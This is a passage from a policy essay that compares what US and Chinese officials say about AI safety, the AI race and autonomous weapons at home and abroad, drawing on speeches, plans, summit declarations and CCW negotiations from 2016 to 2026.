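The timing also counts against the idea that China wrote its safety language for foreigners. In September 2021, an expert committee of China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines that included the call to keep AI under human control, two years before Xi put it in the Global AI Governance Initiative. The guidelines were not binding and came from a single ministry, but a phrase invented to impress other governments would more likely have appeared abroad first.

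MIRI's memo is of limited use on this question because nearly all of its examples come from speeches at Davos or the UN, international declarations, or interviews and letters by Chinese scientists. Only one, a report by The Economist on the 2024 plenum, concerns a party document for use at home. The memo shows that Chinese officials often say they want cooperation, but people who think such statements are meant for foreign audiences already accept that officials make them. Sheehan's 2024 article makes a similar point about the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that China signed at a British summit in 2023. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and signing it helped Beijing keep its place in international talks.

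The scientists' views carry more weight because, according to Sheehan, senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate. In 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 guidelines, signed a paper warning that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. Leaders who regularly take advice from such people have probably heard the argument in private.

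The two readings may be more compatible than their supporters suggest. Louis Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the party's control. A party that fears losing control of what people read has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody can control. Its concern could be sincere and still lead to rules that people in freer countries would find frightening.

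In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes growing concern among the public, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials that AI will cause job losses. The party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety, which gives it a reason to keep coverage at home cheerful even while officials take the risks seriously. Upbeat coverage is therefore poor evidence that officials are unconcerned.

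Sheehan suggests a more practical check for American negotiators than comparing speeches. They can't simply believe Chinese officials who say that they take a risk "very seriously", but a long technical discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. This tests whether the concern is real, but doesn't show that China will go slower. Sheehan notes that China's extensive rules have not dramatically slowed innovation so far.

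### How China answered calls for a slowdown

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown. This gave China's leaders an unusual chance to say what they thought of slowing down. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that some mainstream Chinese media covered the statements, but the government made no official comment.

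The government responded only after 12 September, when Amodei published an essay that set out a plan for a slowdown and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In Chinese, the Global Times described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War script". In English, it published Qi Xijia's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

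Readers in China and abroad therefore received the same answer, but it mainly addressed the export controls. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official attacks barely addressed the idea of slowing down, and argue that the party will always respond first to an attack on itself. In the wider Chinese technology and policy community, they found more skepticism than outright rejection. Many doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan would not work, and some influential policy experts privately expressed interest in slowing down.

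The official reply is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse a slowdown offered without export controls. The earlier silence is slightly stronger evidence, because for two months officials could have welcomed the idea without endorsing any attack on China. But they may have thought that American companies were not serious, or that only governments could make such an offer.

On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Hamza Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) relays the remarks from a South China Morning Post report.

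In 2021 Gao coauthored one of the first prominent Chinese papers on how a self-improving AI could far surpass human intelligence, with results that would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. By 2024 Gao was calling human-level AI a distant possibility. An adviser can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still want China to build it as fast as possible, if the danger seems far enough away or safeguards seem likely to be ready in time.

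## What the United States says about AI at home and abroad

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both told Americans that their country had to lead the world in AI. Abroad, Biden's officials asked other governments, including China's, to help manage the dangers of AI, while Trump's officials announced that the United States would reject international attempts to govern the technology. The consistency test is therefore harder for Biden to pass than for Trump, because Trump's government did not promise restraint abroad and so could not break that promise at home.

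### Cooperation and chip controls under Biden

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to those risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

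Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, later defended competing with China while also talking to it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, written for international readers, Sullivan (2026) admitted that the Geneva talks had produced no significant results, although the two sides had identified risks that needed more work. He also wrote that he had worked hard to keep the United States in the lead. In his view, intense competition made diplomacy more necessary, since it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers.

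At least one ally praised the cooperative message, though a close ally was unlikely to say anything else in public. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, a speech at a UN Security Council meeting on AI, the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for American leadership in governing AI, including the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject.

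At home, Biden emphasized winning more. On 13 January 2025 he said of AI, "We must stay in the lead", and warned against moving the industry abroad, as Khalid (2025) reported for NPR. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken* (2025), he also described a "fierce competition" over the future of the economy, technology and human values, and said that the United States was winning.

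Two days later, in *Remarks*, his televised farewell address, Biden (2025) warned Americans that without safeguards AI could threaten their rights, privacy, work and national security. He said AI had to be "safe and trustworthy and good for all humankind", and two sentences later that "America, not China, must lead the world in the development of AI".

An observer could make Biden's home message match his foreign one or clash with it by choosing which sentence to quote. The full speech differs in emphasis from what his officials said abroad but doesn't contradict it, because they had offered to discuss risks and had never promised that American companies would slow down. The speech is also weak evidence of how much Biden was willing to give up for safety, since he was leaving office five days later and nobody could hold him to it. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive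 order on AI.

### What Biden's officials said in private

The most quoted account of the Biden administration's private views is the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (18 January 2025), by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. They wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China, and that each move was meant to keep China from getting there first. The officials also worried about misinformation and job losses, but in private, according to the column, "Nothing else matters, they basically said."

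Those words are the reporters' summary of what several unnamed officials told them, not a direct quotation. They are also not Sullivan's, although the column opens with an interview with him. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the news site Transformer, repeats the line without the word "basically", which makes it look more like an official's own words.

On the record, Sullivan was less single-minded. He told Axios that he was not an "AI doomer" but that the government had to manage the risks, and he named the spread of lethal weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. He also thought Trump should try to agree with Xi on a global framework for AI. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later described the interview as being about the catastrophic risk of losing the contest with China, which leaves out his other worries.

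Sullivan's statements to different audiences match fairly well. When a White House briefing that January turned to the greatest threat to national security, he named the speed at which AI would change the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). He said AI would work either for Americans or against them, and he used almost the same phrase for foreign readers a year later.

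If the Axios summary is accurate, the administration was more preoccupied with China in private than in public. The chip controls make that plausible, because they hurt American chipmakers as well as Chinese ones. But officials who brief reporters anonymously expect their views to be published, so what they say may differ from what they tell each other in private. Officials about to leave office also had reason to present a tough policy on China as their legacy.

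A preoccupation with China also does not show that the talk of safety was insincere. Transformer traces the chip controls partly to officials who feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and who thought the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Such officials could sincerely want safer AI and think that denying chips to China would help achieve it. The record suggests that the administration meant what it said about managing risks but did not intend to give up the American lead to do so.

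### Trump's officials in Paris, Washington, New York and New Delhi

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that his subject was AI opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference, meaning Bletchley (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). The speech was partly a rebuke to European regulators (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, then repeated his warning about overregulation in an editorial, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*.

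The administration told its own agencies much the same in July, when it published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The first line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan recommends removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster and discouraging states from regulating AI. On international rules, the administration complains in the plan that "too many of these efforts have advocated for burdensome regulations", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

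In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance", according to Axios (2025). He also called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Biden administration had chaired a discussion of AI in the same council, and the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes the change of tone.

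Kratsios gave the same answer at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he said, adding that the administration had often said so before, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled Vance's attempt to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity.

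So the administration deliberately said the same thing at home and abroad. In another UN statement in 2025, on military AI, the United States cited both the Action Plan and the president's "clearly stated policy" against global governance. But these texts are not independent, because Kratsios's office helped lead the work on the Action Plan, according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan*, and Kratsios then gave the speeches in New York and New Delhi. The match shows that one office kept to its position and that the White House allowed it to.

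The United States departed from this total rejection in small ways. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. By June 2026, according to Nextgov, a State Department official saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" while still opposing global standards. These steps committed the government to very little, but they make its conduct slightly more cooperative than its speeches.

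The Action Plan is also more careful in places than its title suggests. ChinaTalk compared it with China's AI+ plan, published 34 days later, and found the American plan far more thorough on cybersecurity and more cautious about how industries should try out AI. Wanting hospitals and power plants to use AI carefully is consistent with rejecting limits on how powerful it becomes.

It is less clear what Trump's officials meant by winning. For many Biden officials, the race was to build AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he could favor selling China chips that Biden's officials wanted to withhold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk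 of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), cites the government's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China as a sign that it has not consistently raced. But the government may have kept using the word "race" while changing what it was racing towards.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's own statements to Americans changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his plan for a slowdown, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Rendall and colleagues, citing a report from that day, also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that America would keep leading China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" on the same day, so each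 government gave the other an excuse not to take a slowdown seriously.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Later that month in Shenzhen he warned of AI's "bad elements" but rejected robust regulation.

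Trump's November remark about "guardrails" and his Shenzhen speech are a valid pair for the consistency test, and they roughly agree. In both, he accepted that AI has dangers but refused to let rules slow the United States down much. The September "hoax" remark and the November one are not a valid pair, because a government can change its mind without lying.

Why Trump changed his tone affects what he is likely to do next. If he had learned something about the technology, he may go further as the evidence grows. If he was responding to voters before the midterm elections in November, his interest may last only as long as theirs. He may also have wanted a friendlier atmosphere before he met Xi. His words fit all three explanations. The task force is slightly better evidence because it takes up officials' time, but a group led by an intelligence chief could spend that time on preventing disasters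 or on beating China.

His condition for accepting guardrails also gives American officials wide discretion. They can reject almost any limit as too risky if they think China is close behind. If they think China is far behind, they can accept the risk of a limit but may see less need to negotiate.

Sincere views that soon change are nearly as unhelpful to a rival as lies. Trump may have meant what he said in both September and November, but a Chinese official who planned around the September statement would still have been wrong about the November one. The change from Biden to Trump was much larger. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, and it is a reason not to rely on any American promise for long.

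### When American officials disagree

Disagreement among officials can also look like insincerity. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The commission advises Congress and can't order or fund such a program, but a foreign reader could mistake its recommendation for U.S. policy, much as the Guardian once mistook a Global Times editorial for Chinese policy.

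Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is harder to judge because he seemed to send conflicting signals himself. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. At about the same time, Transformer notes, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

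Bessent made these statements on one subject within a few weeks, so they pass the first steps of the comparison, but they don't contradict each other. He could want to talk to China and also want America to write the rules, and a negotiator about to meet a rival has good reason to reassure hawks first. An observer would learn more from what he proposed in the talks.

When officials contradict one another, the statements of those who control the policy matter most. On chip exports, the president and the Commerce Department count for more than Congress's advisers or a company's chief executive. Simply counting hawkish and dovish statements would hide this difference, because the people who talk most about the race often have the least authority over policy.

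### Where the race story comes from

Transformer's investigation traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using this fear. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

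The table shows how differently people have used the race. The first two columns come from Transformer, and the third is an inference from each company's business.

| Speaker | What the race with China required | Likely commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, to the Senate in 2018 | No limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee | Rapid adoption of AI by the military | Defense contracts, such as the $249 million deal Scale won in 2022 |
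| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | More chip sales |
| OpenAI, in advice on the Action Plan | Faster data center construction and looser copyright rules for training data | Cheaper and faster training |

Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about chips from the rivalry between the United States and China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some of the speakers surely believe what they say, as Transformer accepts, and a company can profit from a true warning.

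Politicians also use this argument. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Congress did not enact the ban. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up regulation to win the race makes sense only if a lead would last, rules slow innovation, and extra speed improves security more than oversight would. He doubts all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

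Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, as arguing that the idea of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer reaches a similar conclusion, but it is not independent support because it draws on a paper that its writer and its editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls. The article criticizes those groups, so this connection doesn't obviously bias it toward its conclusion.

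The evidence about Beijing is more useful than the evidence about American motives. China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan only proposes to "explore development paths" for it. Transformer found no sign that the government was gathering the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. China's leading AI companies have also had far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion, including its public offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

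### The case that the contest is real

Those who see a real contest can accept nearly all of this. They can point out that China did publish a plan to lead the world in AI and that Chinese companies have come close to doing so. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched some American models at lower cost. The Atlantic Council then urged Trump to consider whether the United States could hold the "commanding heights" of technology, a phrase China's Central Committee later used in its instructions to officials. Abiri cites the shrinking gap as an argument against racing, but it can also be an argument for racing, because a country is more likely to lose a close contest.

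The belief in a contest also extends beyond the AI industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a later column published on 2 June, called it one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden shared, and said virtually everyone who studied the rivalry held it too. The column quoted David Sacks's prediction that future armies would consist of drones and robots. If he is right, neither country can ignore the other's progress, even if both see AI mainly as a way to grow their economies.

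Some people go further and think that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Once AI can do most AI research, progress speeds up and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and defenses that nobody can match, and can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. On this view, it hardly matters that Beijing is not racing today, because China could start tomorrow and a country that waited for proof might be too late.

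That argument depends on whoever leads the race keeping control of its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the main point on which people who expect human extinction disagree. The argument also concerns what China could do and gives no evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. The same reasoning would also give Beijing a reason to race against Washington.

The two camps are partly arguing about different races. There is strong evidence of a contest over markets, military uses and technological prestige, much of it from China's own plans. There is some evidence that Beijing has been racing towards superintelligence, but it is much weaker. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's main goal. The party journal Qiushi discussed an intelligence explosion in November 2026, but as a danger that the world should manage together. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is fairly well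 supported if it concerns only the race to superintelligence, but it fails when applied to the whole rivalry.

Zhou Hui, a Chinese lawyer who helped draft the AI+ plan, hinted at how Beijing balances speed against safety. In an interview quoted by ChinaTalk, he said the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk", a view Vance could also have expressed in Paris.

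### What a Chinese reader can infer

A Chinese official who reads English can see nearly all of this, including the speeches, the Action Plan, the companies' lobbying and the leaks to reporters. American leaders know this, so the official learns very little from finding that their messages at home and abroad match. The official should look instead for American statements that put the speaker at some disadvantage.

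Hawkish statements about China seldom carry much political risk for American officials. If mentioning China helps to pass a bill or win a contract, people will mention it to promote bills and contracts they would have wanted anyway. The constant talk of a race is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the government is determined to race. A call for restraint is more informative, since American officials who make one risk looking soft. Trump risked less than most when he accepted guardrails, because hawks are less likely to look soft when they make conciliatory statements.

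The official can more safely infer that Washington wants to stay ahead. That wish appeared in both presidents' speeches and in the private account of Biden's officials, and Biden's government backed it with chip controls that cost American companies money. The official can infer less confidently how far Washington would go, because Trump later allowed some of the sales those controls had blocked and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

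He can also conclude that Biden's diplomats were probably sincere about discussing risks, but that their sincerity did not bind their successors. He would do best to wait for a rule that American companies must obey before judging the guardrails of November 2026.

Other Chinese readers may be more willing to take American rhetoric at face value, and some have reasons to. At a conference in Shanghai that Samm Sacks was attending when the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Their opponents could now quote the White House. They could also cite the plan's mentions of national security. ChinaTalk counted 24 of these, compared with one in the Chinese plan.

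Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. An American executive who exaggerates the race to win a contract, or a politician who does so to defeat a regulation, usually has an audience in Washington in mind. But officials in Beijing also hear these claims and have to guess how much to believe.

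## Military AI, where promises of restraint are specific

Xi's call for AI to stay under human control is too vague to test, but military promises can be much more exact. A government can say that it won't use a weapon that picks its own targets, or that no machine will decide to launch a nuclear missile. An observer can then look for the same limit in the dictionaries, journals and directives that the armed forces publish for their own officers.

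But an exact promise depends on how its terms are defined. A government that chooses its definition carefully can offer other countries a ban while telling its own officers to build the weapons those countries thought it would cover, without saying anything false to either.

### China's 2018 call for a ban

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, from December 2016, China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and warned that developing and using them would make wars cheaper and more frequent.

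On 13 April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked for details, the delegation said it supported banning use, but not development or production, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). At the same meeting, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected any negotiation of new law, so China sounded like the most restrained of the major military powers.

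Four days later Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the Chinese air force had released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the statement in Geneva. The contest would also explore new ideas for combat between intelligent swarms. The campaigners' report confirms Kania's account of what the diplomats said, but the information about the contest comes from her account of the air force's announcement. Nothing in her account suggests that the air force timed the announcement to match the diplomats' statement.

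Even if every detail is right, the two announcements don't contradict each other, because a contest is part of development and China had offered to ban only use. China makes a similar distinction with nuclear weapons, which it builds but promises not to use first. Still, a ban on use alone is a weak restraint, because an army that already has the weapons can quickly break the promise. Kania concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own autonomous weapons.

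### What the definition leaves out

A few days before the 2018 statement, China gave the meeting a paper that listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used nearly the same list to define an "unacceptable" weapon. The last column of the table gives invented examples of weapons that lack each characteristic.

| Characteristic | What China means by it | A weapon that lacks it |
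|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A scout drone that finds targets for artillery |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone that asks a person for permission to fire |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A missile with a working self-destruct command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that attacks only tanks |
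| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what humans expected | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

China proposed that countries work towards a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the laws of war. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate them. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks but can't be stopped is not "acceptable", but it doesn't have all five characteristics either.

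The Pentagon's definition is much broader. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Marine Corps Association. Suppose a swarm of armed drones hunts for tanks without further orders, runs on fixed software and returns when its commander recalls it. The Pentagon would call the swarm autonomous, but it lacks at least three of the five characteristics in China's definition. China could therefore call for a ban on autonomous weapons, as it defines them, while buying these drones.

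Each condition China adds narrows the class of banned weapons, and these five leave very little in it. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately could easily attack the army that launched it, so even a ruthless government would have little use for one. Promising not to use such weapons is therefore as easy for a government racing its rivals as for a restrained one. A rival can learn almost nothing from the promise, even if it matches everything China's officers read.

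The Chinese military's dictionary shows how little the two definitions overlap. Kania quotes a 2011 entry that defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. If such a weapon works as described, it does not kill indiscriminately, so the diplomats' ban does not cover it.

A narrow definition can also be sincere. The CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which China offers as a model, prohibits only lasers designed to blind people permanently. China argued in 2022 that broader talks would produce more disagreements and might fail, and a government that wanted some rule to pass could reasonably think so. Terms also confuse people outside diplomacy. According to Brookings, American and Chinese experts in an unofficial dialogue on military AI found they needed parallel glossaries to understand each other.

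China has not asked steadily for a narrow rule, which makes it harder to believe that it wants one. The April 2018 paper did not repeat China's earlier support for a binding protocol, although the Chinese delegation called for one within days. The 2022 paper supported a legal ban again. China's *Working paper* (2025), written for a CCW meeting that November, asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns and did not mention a ban.

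### What Chinese officers read

Chinese military writers expect AI to change how wars are fought. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) drew on Chinese-language documents to describe how the armed forces hoped to use it, including for drone swarms, electronic warfare and helping commanders make decisions. According to the abstract of a later article by Kania, which the China scholar Andrew Erickson (2021) posted, Chinese military leaders think "informatized" warfare, built on information networks, is giving way to "intelligentized" warfare, built on AI. They want to overtake the American military during the change.

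In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, told a CCW conference that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post (SCMP) in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Opposing "absolute" superiority does not rule out seeking ordinary superiority, so the statement is compatible with a plan to overtake the United States, even though it sounds otherwise. The word "indiscriminate" similarly does not rule out weapons that choose their targets well.

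China's spending is also consistent with its military writing. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) reported that the Chinese military and defense industry were investing heavily in robotics and swarming, but that the sophistication of their supposedly autonomous weapons was hard to judge. These investments are stronger evidence than essays on the future of war. An officer's article has far less authority than an order, and a 2011 dictionary entry is a poor comparison for a 2018 diplomatic paper.

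China's messages at home and abroad about human control of weapons may be more consistent than the talk of swarms suggests. Kania thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because it insists on centralized command and hesitates to give even its human officers much independence. The military seemed fairly comfortable with a person supervising a weapon without directly controlling it, but not with a weapon that nobody could control. So the Communist Party has its own reasons to keep its promise of human control, but those reasons don't limit how many weapons the military builds or how quickly.

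### What the United States promised, and what it told its own forces

The United States made a smaller promise. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them, but the directive does not ban them.

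A month later, American officials launched a Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Under the nonbinding declaration, governments should test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off. The launch surprised the summit's organizers, according to the European Leadership Network, and the summit's own text apparently left out any mention of the declaration so that countries such as China would still sign. In 2024 Washington was still recruiting countries to join, War on the Rocks reported.

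The foreign and domestic messages of 2023 match well, and this match is stronger evidence of sincerity than most because the directive is an order to officials. But the directive lets the Pentagon decide the hardest question, which is what level of judgment is appropriate. An American diplomat could therefore describe the policy honestly to foreigners and still promise them very little.

American officers also write eagerly about autonomous weapons. The same Marine Corps journal article suggests that combining them with drones could give Marines an edge, and cites conflict with China as a scenario that shapes planning. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023), written by a Marine reservist and published in another American military journal, describes AI as a major part of a race between the two countries. Armies generally want better weapons, so articles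 like these are weak evidence of bad faith by either government.

The tone at home changed under Trump. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy does not contradict the 2023 declaration, because a military can adopt AI quickly and still test it. The two texts also come from different administrations, so comparing them is a poor test of consistency.

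The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is more informative than the slogan. The Pentagon banned the use of Anthropic's model Claude after the company required guarantees about how the military would use it, according to a student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The ban meant giving up a leading model, so it is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to use AI. It is weaker evidence about what the Pentagon would do with that freedom, because officials may accept the rules but object to a supplier setting them.

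### How both governments acted at the summits

Neither government has signed consistently, even though none of the summit documents was legally binding.

| Meeting | What governments could support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A modest "Call to Action" | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A more detailed "Blueprint for Action" | Endorsed it | Declined |
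| A Coruña, February 2026 | "Pathways to Action", with 20 principles | Declined | Declined |
| Geneva (CCW), November 2026 | Negotiations on a binding treaty | Preferred voluntary norms | Supported or would accept a new protocol |

About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. China Daily's *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024) carried the same story without the clause about China's refusal or the words naming China among the supporters of the 2023 text. The omissions look like censorship, but China Daily may have printed an earlier draft, since its version puts the 2023 summit in Amsterdam and the other correctly puts it in The Hague. China Daily is also an English-language paper, so it is a poor guide to what people in China heard.

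Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Its principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 supporters, which did not include the United States or China.

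The United States refused to sign even though much of the text resembled what it had asked other countries to accept in 2023. The refusal is consistent with a government that had become less willing to limit itself. But a Reuters report in Dawn says tension between Washington and its European allies made several countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, so the refusal may have had little to do with AI. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries won't accept any. A restrained government in that position might also refuse to sign.

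China's record looks odd in a different way. It declined two voluntary texts, but at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 it said it supported a new protocol or would accept one, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). China can explain the difference by the forum, since it had told CCW members a year earlier that their convention was the best place to discuss autonomous weapons.

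Supporting a protocol there also carried little risk for China, because all 128 members of the CCW have to agree and China could expect Russia and the United States to object. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries for blocking treaty negotiations, but diplomats quoted in the Guardian report said Russia was filibustering and the Americans were looking for a compromise. The conference told a group of experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. China's support will be more informative about its sincerity if those experts propose a definition that covers weapons China already owns.

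### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

The scope of the two texts may explain the difference. The Seoul blueprint asked for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles would therefore fall under the Seoul blueprint but not the Lima statement. China may also have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

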